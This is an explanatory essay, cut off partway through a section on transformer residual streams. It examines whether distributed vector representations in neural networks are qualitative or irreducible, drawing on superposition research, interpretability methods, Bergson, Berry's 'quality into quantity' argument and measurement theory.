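# Whether distributed numerical representations in neural networks can be called qualitative

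## What is a distributed representation?

In a distributed representation, many units of a network together code each item, and each unit helps code many items. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image classifiers, hold much of their information in this form. They represent a word or an image as a long list of numbers, and usually no single number has a meaning of its own. Some writers conclude that such representations are qualitative, or that nothing simpler could replace them. Others regard them as ordinary quantities that are hard to read. Judging between these views requires knowing what the numbers are, how a network arrives at them, and what researchers can do with them.

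### Units, weights and activation vectors

A neural network consists of simple computing elements, called units or neurons, arranged in layers. A unit receives numbers from the layer before it and multiplies each one by a weight, which sets how strongly that input affects the result. It adds up the products, usually with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. One common function leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if a unit with weights 0.5 and −2 and no constant receives the inputs 3 and 1, the total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the unit outputs 0. If the inputs were 3 and 0.5, it would output 0.5.

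Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network does well on a large body of examples. The weights then stay fixed, while the outputs of the units change with every input. A layer's activation vector is the ordered list of its units' outputs for one input. It is a point in a space with one axis per unit. With two units the space is like a sheet of paper, with three it is like a room, and for a real layer it has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The vector is natural to study because a layer in a simple feedforward network fully determines everything that the later layers compute, as Bau (2024) points out in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*. The vector therefore contains all the information about the input that the network still has at that stage.

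Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4's tokenizer splits into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Older models gave each word a single vector, so "bank" had the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The transformer, the design behind current chatbots, computes a vector for each token at each layer, taking the surrounding words into account.

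### Local and distributed codes

The simplest way to represent a set of things is to give each its own unit, which *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) called a local representation. That chapter, a founding text of connectionism (the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks), argued for distributed representations instead, in which a pattern of activity over many units stands for each thing and each unit belongs to many patterns. Three units that only signalled "dog" would meet the first condition but not the second, because the dog would be spread over several units that no other pattern shared. Van Gelder, whose own definition rests on sharing, complained in 1991 that connectionists had not always kept the two ideas apart. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* recounts the dispute.

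Hinton and colleagues claimed that distributed codes help networks generalize. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights on connections from the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so its outputs for "gorilla" automatically change too. In a local code, this learning would not affect the gorilla unit. The drawback of a distributed code is that no one place holds the fact about chimpanzees, since every weight involved also helps to store other facts.

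Another advantage is precision, and here the arithmetic goes against intuition. Let each unit respond to any point within a circular zone, let the zones overlap, and ask how finely the pattern of active units pins down where a point lies. For *n* units with zones of radius *r* in a space of *k* dimensions, the accuracy grows in proportion to *n* × *r*^(*k*−1). In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate, although each unit on its own has become vaguer. (Hinton and colleagues add that this works only if few points need coding at the same time. That condition will come back.)

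Bau credits the three authors with the view that the cooperation of units is "essentially irreducible". Parts of their chapter are more modest. It presents distributed representations as one way of implementing more abstract schemes, though one with unexpected properties of its own, and it describes patterns that divide into a part shared by all apes and a part that distinguishes the chimpanzee.

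### Directions and features

If single units are the wrong place to look, the next candidate is combinations of units. A direction is a fixed combination of units along which one can measure activation vectors. The measurement is a dot product, which multiplies the vector and the direction entry by entry and adds up the results. The dot product of (2, 1) and (3, −1) is 6 − 1 = 5. When the direction has length one, the dot product is the distance the vector extends along it, with a negative sign if the vector points the other way. A unit computes this same sum before its cut-off, with its weights as the direction, so a unit in the next layer can pick out a direction in the current layer in a single step.

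The best-known evidence that directions carry meaning comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". The step from a male word to its female counterpart is thus roughly the same whichever pair one starts with. Millière and Buckner also give a grammatical example, in which "walking" minus "walked" plus "swam" is close to "swimming".

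Such a direction codes what researchers call a feature, meaning a property of the input that a network represents and uses, whether or not people have a word for it. The term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) loosely defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular. They had also considered counting any function of the input, but that would include "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features. Restricting the term to properties that people understand would exclude, for example, a chemical regularity that a protein-folding program had discovered and nobody had named. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add the causal requirement that strengthening or suppressing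 a feature should change the network's behaviour accordingly.

If features are directions, an activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

### Three features in two units

Two units can code three features, provided the features rarely occur together. The directions that code the three features can't all be at right angles, because a space with two axes has room for only two such directions.

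The two units could code fur, wheels and lettering in a picture by the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which have length one and are 120 degrees apart. A picture containing only fur produces the vector (1, 0). Its dot product with the fur direction is 1, and with each of the others it is −0.5. The two readings of −0.5 are interference, meaning readings for features that are not in the picture. Both are negative, so a cut-off at zero removes them. The table gives rounded readings for this case and some harder ones.

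| In the picture | Activation vector | Readings for fur, wheels, lettering | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Wheels | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Fur and wheels | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Fur, wheels and lettering | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the code represents it perfectly. When two are present, the readings show the right features at half their strength. When all three are present at full strength, the arrows cancel, and the vector is the same as for a blank picture.

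Superposition means coding more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn to do this without being designed to. They trained networks to compress a list of artificial features into a smaller number of units and then restore the list. A network with two units and no cut-off at the output kept only the two most important features. With the cut-off, the result depended on how rare the features were. When five features were present most of the time, the network again kept two. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is the equilateral triangle above, which gives each feature two-thirds of a dimension by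 Elhage and colleagues' measure.

These were tiny networks trained on invented data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of what they found would carry over to real networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts units that respond to several unrelated things, but such units can also arise when a network has enough units to give each feature its own.

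### Composition and superposition

"Distributed" can refer to two arrangements that are easy to confuse, composition and superposition. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note with the same title as the 1986 chapter, distinguishes them using examples borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen possible items. A local code has one unit for each item, so it needs sixteen units. A code with one unit for each colour and one for each shape needs eight, and represents a green square by switching on "green" and "square". Olah calls this composition, where features combine to describe an item. A code with maximum superposition needs only four units, each on or off, because they have sixteen possible patterns and each item can be assigned one arbitrarily. The items then share all the units, and in general no unit or weighted sum of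 units corresponds to "green".

Composition helps a network generalize, since whatever it learns about green applies to green things of every shape. But it can lose information about which features belong together. If red, blue, circle and square are all active at once, the code doesn't specify whether the circle is red or blue. Hinton and colleagues had described this as the binding problem. Superposition increases capacity, but recovering the items requires something like a cut-off.

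The arrangements also use the same patterns of activity, so they limit each other. If features can combine freely, every pattern of on and off units already describes some combination, whereas if features never combine, every pattern can stand for a separate item. Real features fall in between because most of them are absent most of the time, and the patterns for combinations that hardly ever occur can represent extra features. In another of Thorpe's codes, for example, units A and B together mean green, D and E together mean square, and colours and shapes can still combine.

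Which arrangement a network uses matters a good deal to the dispute about irreducibility. If a representation is compositional, we can understand it through a manageable list of features rather than a vastly larger number of combinations. Superposition hides such features from anyone who looks at one unit at a time, but they may still be present.

### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

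A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activation vectors. To test whether a layer codes grammatical tense, for example, the researcher collects its vectors for many sentences, labels each as past or present, and fits a direction and a threshold that separate the two groups. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the layer contains information about tense. But the network may not use that information, and the probe's success may suggest a feature that does not exist. Olah's sixteen-unit local code has no unit for red, yet a probe can detect red perfectly by adding up the four units for red things.

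In an intervention, researchers change an activation vector while the network runs and observe the effect on its output. They might add a multiple of some direction, subtract the vector's component along it, or substitute the vector from a different input. The remaining layers then compute from the altered vector. Barez and colleagues cite work that found a single direction in which changing the activations makes a language model more or less likely to refuse requests. They warn that this direction may not be the only or complete representation of refusal, but the result is evidence that the model uses it, which a probe cannot provide.

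Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to have a property in mind. It is a second network, trained to rebuild activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. For each vector, it computes a strength for every direction, and training pushes nearly all of these strengths to zero while keeping the rebuilt vector close to the original. The researcher then looks at the inputs on which a direction is strongly active and tries to identify what they have in common. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) describes an early case in which a layer of 512 units yielded more than 4,000 such directions.

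### Thousands of dimensions

Drawings of arrows on paper are misleading in one important way, because the angles between random directions cluster more tightly around 90 degrees as dimensions are added. Karlgren and Kanerva (2021) wrote *Semantics in High-Dimensional Space* to warn about this. About 17 per cent of random pairs are within 10 degrees of a right angle in three dimensions, compared with more than 99.99999 per cent in 1,000 dimensions.

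Superposition causes much less interference in high-dimensional spaces than the triangle suggests. Two random directions of length one in 1,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in size, compared with 0.5 in the two-unit example, and Elhage and colleagues note that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. An angle of 70 degrees is rare in such a space and indicates a close relation, although on paper it looks like no relation at all. Two vectors that are close to a third also need not be close to each other. In Karlgren and Kanerva's example, "glass" is notably close to both "gin" and "silicate", which are unrelated.

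Anyone with access to a network can print out every weight and activation, and some single units have a clear meaning, such as the curve detectors in certain image classifiers. Barez and colleagues also cite recent work that finds the wide inner layers of transformers easier to interpret than other parts. But most attempts to interpret a network unit by unit have left researchers puzzled. Dreyer and colleagues (2024), whose examples appear in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), found a unit in an image classifier that responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another that responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), one attempt to explain the neurons of the language model GPT-2 produced a good match for more than 1,000 of them but failed for the vast majority.

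The same is true of the two-unit network. A value of 0.5 on its first unit may come from fur at half strength or from fur and wheels together at full strength, and the 0.5 alone is not enough to tell which.

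## What would it mean to call a representation qualitative or irreducible?

Reading the second unit as well resolves the ambiguity of that 0.5. Fur at half strength gives the vector (0.5, 0), while fur and wheels together give (0.5, 0.87). Someone who called this representation irreducible might mean only that one unit is not enough to identify the features, or they might mean that the representation has no separate parts or that nobody could put it into words. The word "qualitative" is just as imprecise.

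### Four senses of "qualitative"

In ordinary speech, a qualitative difference is a difference in kind rather than amount. Red and loud differ in kind because no amount of anything turns a colour into a volume, whereas 3 kg and 5 kg differ only in amount because adding 2 kg to the first gives the second. In the two-unit network, the vectors for fur and wheels have the same length but point in different directions, so neither is a larger amount of the other. Whether this makes them different in kind depends on what numbers can measure, which is a question for measurement theory.

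Mathematicians use the word differently. In the qualitative theory of differential equations, for example, they study whether a swinging pendulum will come to rest, without calculating where it is at each second. The answer is the same for pendulums of many lengths and weights. A property is qualitative in this structural sense if it depends only on relations among the numbers, so that it stays the same when the numbers change but the relations don't. Stretching a rubber band, for instance, changes the distances along it, but it remains a loop.

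Structural properties can even include relations of larger and smaller. Widder's *The Mathematics of Continuous Multiplicities* recounts how the mathematician Bernhard Riemann considered spaces in which a length cannot be moved from place to place as a ruler. In such spaces, we can compare two regions only if one contains the other, and we can then tell which is larger but not by how much. Riemann still counted this as part of the theory of quantity, so a representation can be qualitative in the structural sense and still be described mathematically.

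Something is indivisible, as the word is used here, if dividing it into parts loses or changes what it is. A joke is easy to cut in half, but it is indivisible in this sense because half a joke is rarely half as funny. A bag of sugar is divisible because halving it changes only the amount of sugar.

The remaining sense is felt quality, the character of an experience, such as the look of red or the taste of coffee. The usual test is to imagine someone who knows every fact about light, eyes and brains but has never seen a colour. If this person would still learn something by seeing red, what they learn is its felt quality. Nobody can run this test on a neural network, and philosophers disagree about what it proves even for people. Theories also differ over whether felt quality could consist entirely of relations between sensations. A rubber band has the structure of a loop but presumably feels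 nothing, so an argument from structure alone would not settle whether a network has felt quality.

### Bergson's two multiplicities

The French philosopher Henri Bergson gave a classic defence of the claim that some wholes are qualitative because dividing them destroys them. In *Time and Free Will* (1889), he distinguished two kinds of multiplicity, or two ways something can be many. He was writing about conscious life, particularly duration, his word for time as people live through it.

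Bergson used the example of counting sheep. To say that a flock contains fifty, a person ignores the differences between the animals, as an officer does when he counts a battalion instead of calling the roll. But the sheep must still differ in position, or they would merge into a single sheep. Bergson argued that this holds even if one imagines them one at a time, because to count them one must keep the earlier sheep in mind and set each new one beside them. Otherwise one only ever has one sheep. He concluded that a numerical multiplicity consists of identical units side by side in a space, even if the space is imaginary.

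Bergson thought that states of consciousness naturally permeate one another, like the notes of a tune. If a player dwells too long on one note, the listener notices a change in the whole phrase rather than the extra length as such. His most careful example is a clock that struck while he was writing. By the time he noticed, four strokes had gone by without his counting them, and they had melted together into a kind of musical phrase. To find out how many there had been, he imagined one stroke, then two, then three. Each time the total effect felt different in character from what he had heard, until he reached four, so he had registered the number as a quality.

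Division affects the two kinds of multiplicity differently. Bergson wrote that a complex feeling may contain many simple elements, but that the feeling has changed as soon as a person perceives them distinctly, whereas a physical body stays the same however anyone analyses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henri Bergson* (2004) illustrates the point with his account of sympathy, in which repugnance passes into fear, fear into sympathy and sympathy into humility. If one separated these feelings, each would have a different nature, and there would be no progress from one to the next. Bergson similarly argued that one can divide the ground under Achilles' stride into any number of lengths, but that the stride itself is a single act.

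The philosopher Gilles Deleuze later described duration as something that "divided only by changing in kind" (quoted in Widder). He also connected the idea with Riemann's work on spaces without a fixed standard of measurement. Widder finds no direct evidence that Riemann influenced Bergson, and their ideas differ because Riemann was describing extended magnitudes, which Bergson classed as numerical.

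Bertrand Russell attacked Bergson's account of number in *The Philosophy of Bergson* (Russell and Carr, 1914). He pointed out that the twelve apostles and the twelve months are collections, while the number 12 is what such collections have in common, and nobody can picture that in space. Confusing the two is like arguing that youth must have two legs because a young man does. Russell also thought that most people count the strokes of a clock without imagining any space, and that Bergson had mistaken a habit of visual thinkers for something all thought requires. Bergson had allowed that people can calculate with the symbol "12" without picturing anything, but he denied that they then have an idea of the number. Russell's objection is less damaging to the point about division, since a feeling could change under analysis whether or not counting requires space.

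Edmund Husserl and the psychologist Carl Stumpf offer a more direct challenge. Deleuze (1969) notes in *Theory of Multiplicities in Bergson* that they too believed a melody has a quality as a whole, and that this quality relates to the notes quite differently from how a total relates to the things counted. But they observed that the more clearly a listener perceives the notes, the more strongly the quality of the whole comes out. If they were right, a whole can have a property that none of its parts has, and analyzing the whole into parts need not destroy that property. This kind of wholeness is weaker than Bergson's, and it is common. For example, no part of a bicycle is a vehicle, but a mechanic can take a bicycle apart and put it back together.

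By Bergson's criteria, an activation vector is a numerical multiplicity. Its entries stand side by side, and two equal entries differ only in their position in the list, like Bergson's sheep. The vector (0.5, 0.87) is the same whether we write it as the fur arrow plus the wheels arrow or as a horizontal arrow plus a vertical one. His argument therefore doesn't carry over directly, but a modified version might if the parts of a vector affected the network differently when separated than when together. Researchers can test this by intervention.

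### Four senses of "reducible"

Bau described the cooperation of units as "essentially irreducible", which leaves open what kind of reduction is supposed to fail. The phrase could refer to at least four kinds, and something can be reducible in one way but not in another.

Numbers fix a property if no two things could have the same numbers and differ in that property. The length and width of a rectangle fix its area. It is easy to say in words that a lottery ticket has won, but the number on the ticket doesn't fix whether it wins, because that also depends on the draw.

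Something is decomposable if one can split it into parts that each have a stable meaning and together account for the whole. A staircase light might have a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and be on whenever exactly one switch is up. Neither switch's position has a stable meaning, because "up" at the bottom means "on" if the top switch is down and "off" if it is up. With ten such switches, the light would be on whenever an odd number of them were up. Someone who knew nine of the positions would still have no idea whether the light was on. The relationship between the switches and the light is therefore not decomposable, but it is expressible in words and compressible, because one short rule covers all 1,024 combinations.

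Something is expressible in words only if a description in ordinary vocabulary would let a listener understand or recognize it. Reading out its numbers doesn't count, because then anything that numbers can specify would be expressible. A computer screen typically mixes each colour from red, green and blue light at 256 levels each, which gives about 16.8 million combinations. Every combination can be broken down into three amounts with a stable meaning, but ordinary language has no separate word for most of the resulting shades.

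According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bergson held that a qualitative multiplicity is inexpressible because its varied elements interpenetrate. The staircase light shows that interpenetration doesn't always make something inexpressible, since its switches work only in combination and a sentence still describes it completely. Bergson's other reason was that a word keeps what many people's impressions have in common and makes a changing feeling seem stable. This could be true even of a feeling with clearly separate parts.

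Finally, a thing is compressible if a much shorter description is enough to reconstruct it. A record of 1,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly has no such description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long records. But the record is fully decomposable, since each entry gives the result of one toss, and anyone can read it aloud.

An activation vector is a list of numbers, so its numbers trivially determine it. The dispute about irreducibility must therefore concern whether distributed representations are decomposable, expressible in words or compressible. The list doesn't include what the vector represents, since (1, 0) stands for fur in the two-unit network and could stand for lettering in another. But this can't be what sets distributed representations apart, because the meaning of a word on a page also depends on how people use it.

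### Claims about the observer and claims about the thing

"Hard to interpret" is a claim about an observer. It depends on who is trying, with which tools and for how long. For well over a thousand years nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs, and in the 1820s scholars learned to do so. The inscriptions had not changed. "Irreducible" is a claim about the thing itself: if a representation is not decomposable, no observer will ever decompose it, however good the tools. (Expressibility in words is a mixed case, because it depends partly on the vocabulary that people happen to have, and they can add to it.)

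Either claim can be true without the other. The staircase light can't be decomposed, but anyone can understand it. A text in an undeciphered script may split into words with stable meanings, even though nobody can read it. So a representation may have parts even if researchers haven't found them. Researchers have failed to explain most of GPT-2's neurons one at a time, which is evidence that single neurons aren't the parts, but combinations of neurons still could be.

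Russell accused Bergson of a related confusion between the act of knowing and what is known. He argued that remembering happens in the present but the remembered event stays in the past, so memory doesn't mix the two times. Bergson could defend his view in the case of feelings, since examining one's own feeling takes place in the same mind as the feeling and may well alter it. This defence doesn't extend to activation vectors, because a researcher can copy one and analyse the copy without affecting the original computation.

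The two-unit network has both kinds of limit. The ambiguity of its first unit is a limit on the observer, who can resolve it by reading the second unit. But a blank picture and one containing all three features both produce the vector (0, 0), so nobody can tell them apart from the vector alone, even with a better tool.

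## Does turning something into numbers remove its quality?

The two pictures that share the vector (0, 0) are indistinguishable only because the network has two units, and a third would separate them. In *Real Abstraction Without Exchange* (March 2026), the media theorist David Berry makes a claim that would apply however many units the network had. He argues that embedding, the step that gives each token its vector, converts differences in what things are into distances between their locations.

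### Coats, linen and vectors

Berry gives the example of a word about carpentry and a word about philosophy. Embedding assigns both words positions in the same space, and any relation the model has learned between them is represented by distances and angles. He calls this a conversion of quality into quantity, and he means it literally, because the program performs the conversion billions of times a day.

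He takes his model from Alfred Sohn-Rethel, an economist and critical theorist who traced abstract thought back to trade in *Intellectual and Manual Labour* (1970). On Sohn-Rethel's account, exchange has three elements: goods with different uses, such as a coat and a length of linen; the act of exchange, in which the parties set those differences aside; and the resulting price, a common measure by which they can compare any good with any other. Sohn-Rethel called this a real abstraction because it happens through what people do in the marketplace, whether or not they know they are abstracting from anything.

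Berry finds the same elements in a language model, with sentences in place of goods, embedding in place of exchange, and geometric position in place of price. He calls the two processes "homologous" rather than analogous, meaning that they share a logical form. They differ in that exchange requires two parties, while embedding requires only the encoder, the part of the network that produces the vectors.

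Berry describes what he thinks disappears in two companion essays. In *Vector Theory*, he describes a shift from asking "what is it?" to asking "where is it?". The model stores no definition of "justice", only a position relative to "fairness", "law" and "revenge", and if those move, "justice" moves too. In *The Vector Medium*, Berry (2026) contrasts embedding with ordinary digitization. A digital photograph is still a photograph, and software can rebuild the picture from the file, but he says that nobody can rebuild the original from an embedding. In CLIP, a system that learned to match images with text, a picture of a cathedral lies near the word "cathedral", and Berry concludes that the space dissolves the distinction between the media. He claims that it also flattens arguments, since "Hegelian freedom" and "Marxian freedom" would be close neighbours although the two ideas are more like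 antagonists.

Leonardo Impett and Fabian Offert's *Vector Media* (2026) uses the term "neural exchange value" for the value that cultural artifacts acquire through their capacity to function as vectors, and not through their meaning or context. AI Forensics' announcement of a lecture by Offert, *Vector Media* (2025), goes further and describes cultural objects as fungible, which in economics means that one can replace another without loss.

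### What Hinton took from Marx

Impett and Offert also found a passage in which Geoffrey Hinton, who later co-wrote the 1986 chapter on distributed representations, cited Marx in his doctoral thesis. This seems to tie the comparison to the history of the field. Berry takes the citation as proof that machine learning borrowed the logic of exchange "consciously and explicitly", and that the social relation missing from the encoder is therefore already present in its design.

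In *Relaxation and its Role in Vision*, Hinton (1977) worked on how a program should interpret a picture when each part has several plausible readings. In his test case, the program had to find a puppet in a heap of overlapping transparent rectangles. A rectangle might be a thigh, an upper arm or no part of the puppet, and each guess constrained the others. Hinton wanted to give the guesses numerical scores so that they could be traded off against each other. He recalled Marx's idea that goods must share some underlying essence if they are to have prices, and wrote that hypotheses must likewise share a property if they are to have scores. He concluded that "the obvious candidate is probability."

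He then proposed giving each hypothesis a cost equal to the negative logarithm of its probability, so that adding costs is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. For example, two independent hypotheses with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 have costs of about 0.69 and 2.30. These add up to about 3.00, which is the cost for their joint probability of 0.05. The best interpretation is the consistent set of hypotheses with the lowest total cost.

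Hinton's method is very different from an embedding layer. He assigned one number to each hypothesis about a picture and kept that number separate from the description of what the hypothesis was about. He pointed out that scoring hypotheses does not require a particular kind of representation, whereas the weighted features of earlier pattern-recognition programs did. The same chapter lists perceptrons, the forerunners of today's networks, among "futile efforts". Berry gives no further steps connecting this passage to learned vectors. His own notes also complicate the lineage, since Frank Rosenblatt, who designed the perceptron, acknowledged the influence of Friedrich Hayek, whose politics were opposed to Marx's. Even a clear lineage could not settle whether embedding removes quality, because that depends on what the numbers do.

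### Numbers that stand for relations

According to the representational theory of measurement, numbers stand for relations that hold among things before anyone assigns a number. Patrick Suppes and Joseph Zinnes set out the theory in *Basic Measurement Theory* (1963), and Krantz, Luce and colleagues developed it at length in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971).

In the early nineteenth century, Friedrich Mohs ranked the hardness of ten minerals by which of them scratched which. A mineral's number on his scale is one more than the number of the other nine it scratches. Talc scratches none and gets 1, quartz scratches six and gets 7, and diamond scratches all nine and gets 10. This method works only if scratching is orderly. If topaz scratches quartz, quartz must not scratch topaz, and if quartz scratches apatite, topaz must scratch apatite too. Conditions like these are the axioms of the scale,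 and anyone with the minerals can check them. If they hold for a set of minerals, and in every pair one mineral scratches the other, then each mineral can be given a number *f* so that *a* scratches *b* exactly when *f*(*a*) > *f*(*b*).

Any numbers that keep the minerals in the same order would work as well as Mohs's. Squaring his values turns quartz from 7 into 49 and topaz from 8 into 64. The new values still fit the fact that topaz scratches quartz, but they would make topaz four times as hard as fluorite (64 to 16) instead of twice as hard (8 to 4). Suppes and Zinnes counted a numerical statement as meaningful only if its truth or falsehood stays the same under every permitted reassignment. "Twice as hard" fails this test, and comparisons of averages can fail it too. Talc and topaz average 4.5, less than apatite's 5, but their squares average 32.5, more than apatite's 25.

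How the numbers may be reassigned depends on the relations they stand for. The psychologist S. S. Stevens used this idea in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) to sort scales into four types.

| Scale | Permitted re-assignment | Survives | Does not survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal (players' shirt numbers) | Any that gives different players different numbers | 5 and 10 are different players | 10 is twice 5 |
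| Ordinal (Mohs hardness) | Any that keeps the order | Topaz is harder than quartz | Topaz is twice as hard as fluorite |
| Interval (Celsius temperature) | A new zero and a new unit | The rise from 10° to 20° is twice the rise from 20° to 25° | 20° is twice as hot as 10° |
| Ratio (length) | A new unit | One plank is twice as long as another | The plank's length is a number above 100 |

The shirt numbers are a problem for Berry's view because they distinguish players without measuring any difference between them. Writing something as a number therefore does not by itself turn quality into quantity. Language models also use numbers as labels. Each token has an identification number before embedding, and token 500 is not half of token 1,000.

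A list of numbers can express a difference in kind. A copper coin and a piece of calcite both score about 3 for hardness, so the Mohs scale doesn't distinguish them, but they differ in colour and density, and a second column for density would separate them. With several columns, there may be no answer to which item is "more". For example, no single scale connects the vectors for fur and wheels. A price can't express a difference in kind because it is a single number, so the comparison between price and position starts to fail here.

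### Do learned vectors measure anything?

Measurement theory does not apply straightforwardly to learned vectors, however. Mohs first observed which minerals scratch which, then chose numbers to fit that order. In training, a model's numbers are adjusted to help it predict text, and researchers identify relations among them afterwards. The fact that the vectors obey the laws of distance does not show that they represent qualitative relations, because any set of points obeys those laws, even a random one.

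A real check would need an independent relation, such as people's judgements of how similar two things are. These judgements do not always behave like distances. Amos Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977) reports that most participants preferred the statement "North Korea is similar to China" to "China is similar to North Korea". The distance between two points is the same in both directions, so distance alone cannot reproduce this preference.

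In *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, Plisiecki (2026) explains why this matters to social scientists, who already use vectors as measuring instruments, for example to trace stereotypes over decades of text or to check whether two personality questionnaires measure the same thing. Researchers have also recovered people's ratings of size, danger, wetness and other properties by measuring word vectors along suitable directions. But developers train and test representations mostly for prediction and retrieval, and a representation that is good at those may still be a poor measuring instrument. In the questionnaire study, which covered 459 scales, the cut-off for deciding that two scales measured the same thing remained largely arbitrary.

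Similarity between vectors reflects more than meaning. Plisiecki reports that in models that take context into account, a word's frequency, capitalization, surrounding punctuation and tokenization can all dominate the geometry of the vectors. Different layers also hold different mixtures of spelling, syntax and meaning, so researchers have to justify which layer they use.

As remedies, he proposes three practical requirements for a usable space. Its similarities should stay stable when researchers retrain on different samples of text. People who don't know what a direction is supposed to measure should agree about what its nearest words have in common. A sentence's vector should move less when it is reworded without changing its meaning than when a small change in wording alters the meaning. These are sensible, but they test reliability and sensitivity, and a space could meet them all without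 anyone having shown which reassignments of its numbers are permitted.

That gap matters even in two dimensions. The arrows for fur, wheels and lettering are all 120 degrees apart. Doubling every entry or rotating the whole picture leaves those angles unchanged. Cubing every entry keeps the order of the values on each axis, just as squaring kept the order of the minerals, but it puts fur about 101 degrees from each of the others and wheels about 158 degrees from lettering. The equal spacing therefore reflects something about the features only if cubing is not allowed. For hardness, scratch tests settle which changes are allowed. Nobody has established an equivalent test for the meanings of words, so claims about order along a well-tested direction are safer than claims that one idea is twice as far away as another.

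Vectors also serve as working parts of a network, and this role is easier to test. Later layers compute with the numbers whether or not those numbers match anyone's idea of similarity, so researchers can change the numbers and see which changes affect the network's output.

### Set aside or removed?

In that second role, vectors are not interchangeable. Traders can swap two goods with the same price, but replacing one activation vector with another of the same length may well change what the network does. The embedding layer is a table with one row for each token. Unless two rows are identical, anyone with the table can recover the token from its vector, so different tokens remain distinct even though they now share a notation.

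Later vectors also preserve more than Berry allows. Plisiecki cites recent work suggesting that a language model's internal states may be invertible, so that someone with enough access could recover the prompt. He notes that this does not extend to averages of many vectors or to directions that researchers derive from them. Berry's claim about reconstruction is closer to the truth for those, and in a note to *The Vector Medium* Berry says that he means "statistical compression" as a theoretical abstraction, not a technical description. His claim about media is weaker still, because Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap* that CLIP keeps images and texts in separate regions of the space they share, so one can still tell from a vector whether it represents an image or a text.

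Berry's best example is "Hegelian freedom" and "Marxian freedom", but he gives no measurement of how close their vectors are. Suppose he is right that they are close, and that both vectors have length one and differ only along a single direction, where "Hegelian freedom" measures 0.22 and "Marxian freedom" measures −0.22. Their dot product is then about 0.90, which is very high for a space with a thousand dimensions, but they are exact opposites in the one respect that a philosopher might care about. A unit in the next layer could use that direction to tell them apart. Probes and interventions are needed to find out whether any real model has such a direction, because a small distance between the vectors doesn't settle the question.

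Comparing the vectors does set the difference aside. A search engine that ranks documents by their similarity to a query reduces each pair of vectors to one number, and two documents can get the same score for quite different reasons. In this respect the score is like a price. Berry's argument therefore has force against systems that rely on similarity scores, which are common, but Berry attributes to embedding what the later comparison does. Bergson's complaint was different, since he thought that division did the damage. Comparison also doesn't destroy the quality it sets aside, because the vectors remain after the ranking, in the same way that a coat is just as warm after it is sold.

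Berry also points to things that are never turned into vectors, such as oral traditions that nobody digitized. This is a real loss, and Impett and Offert describe it well with their idea that things count only if a system can embed them. But the loss comes from what people collect, and it would be just as serious if the machine stored text instead of numbers.

Berry himself says that after embedding, all that remains of what a thing once meant is its coordinate's relations to other coordinates. A representation that consists in its relations is qualitative in the structural sense, so even on his account one kind of quality may survive the conversion. He also accepts Impett and Offert's observation that GPT-4, Claude and Llama can put the same concept at different coordinates. By the measurement theorists' standard, the individual coordinates therefore mean nothing on their own, and any meaning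 the vectors have must lie in relations that the models share.

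## If all the numbers change, does the representation stay the same?

The two-unit network shows how meaning could lie in relations. Suppose we rotate its three feature arrows 30 degrees anticlockwise and keep the axes fixed.

| Feature | Vector before | Vector after |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | (1, 0) | (0.87, 0.5) |
| Wheels | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.87, 0.5) |
| Lettering | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0, −1) |

All six coordinates are different, but the dot product of fur and wheels is still −0.5, as are the other two dot products. Every arrow still has length one.

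The network gives the same answers as before, provided that the directions it uses to read the features turn as well. If they stayed put, a picture of fur would give readings of 0.87, 0 and −0.87 instead of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the arrows turned by 120 degrees and the reading directions didn't, the network would take fur for wheels. There must also be no cut-off that acts on the two units separately, because it would remove different amounts before and after the turn. (In this network the cut-off comes later, after the readings.)

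### Preferred axes in transformers

The main data path of a transformer meets these conditions, at least in theory. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that runs through the whole network. A layer multiplies this vector by a matrix, a grid of weights that computes many weighted sums at once. After further processing, the layer uses another matrix to produce a vector that it adds back to the stream. The cut-offs are inside the layers, so anyone can rotate the stream and adjust the matrices to compensate, which changes the network's numbers but not its outputs.

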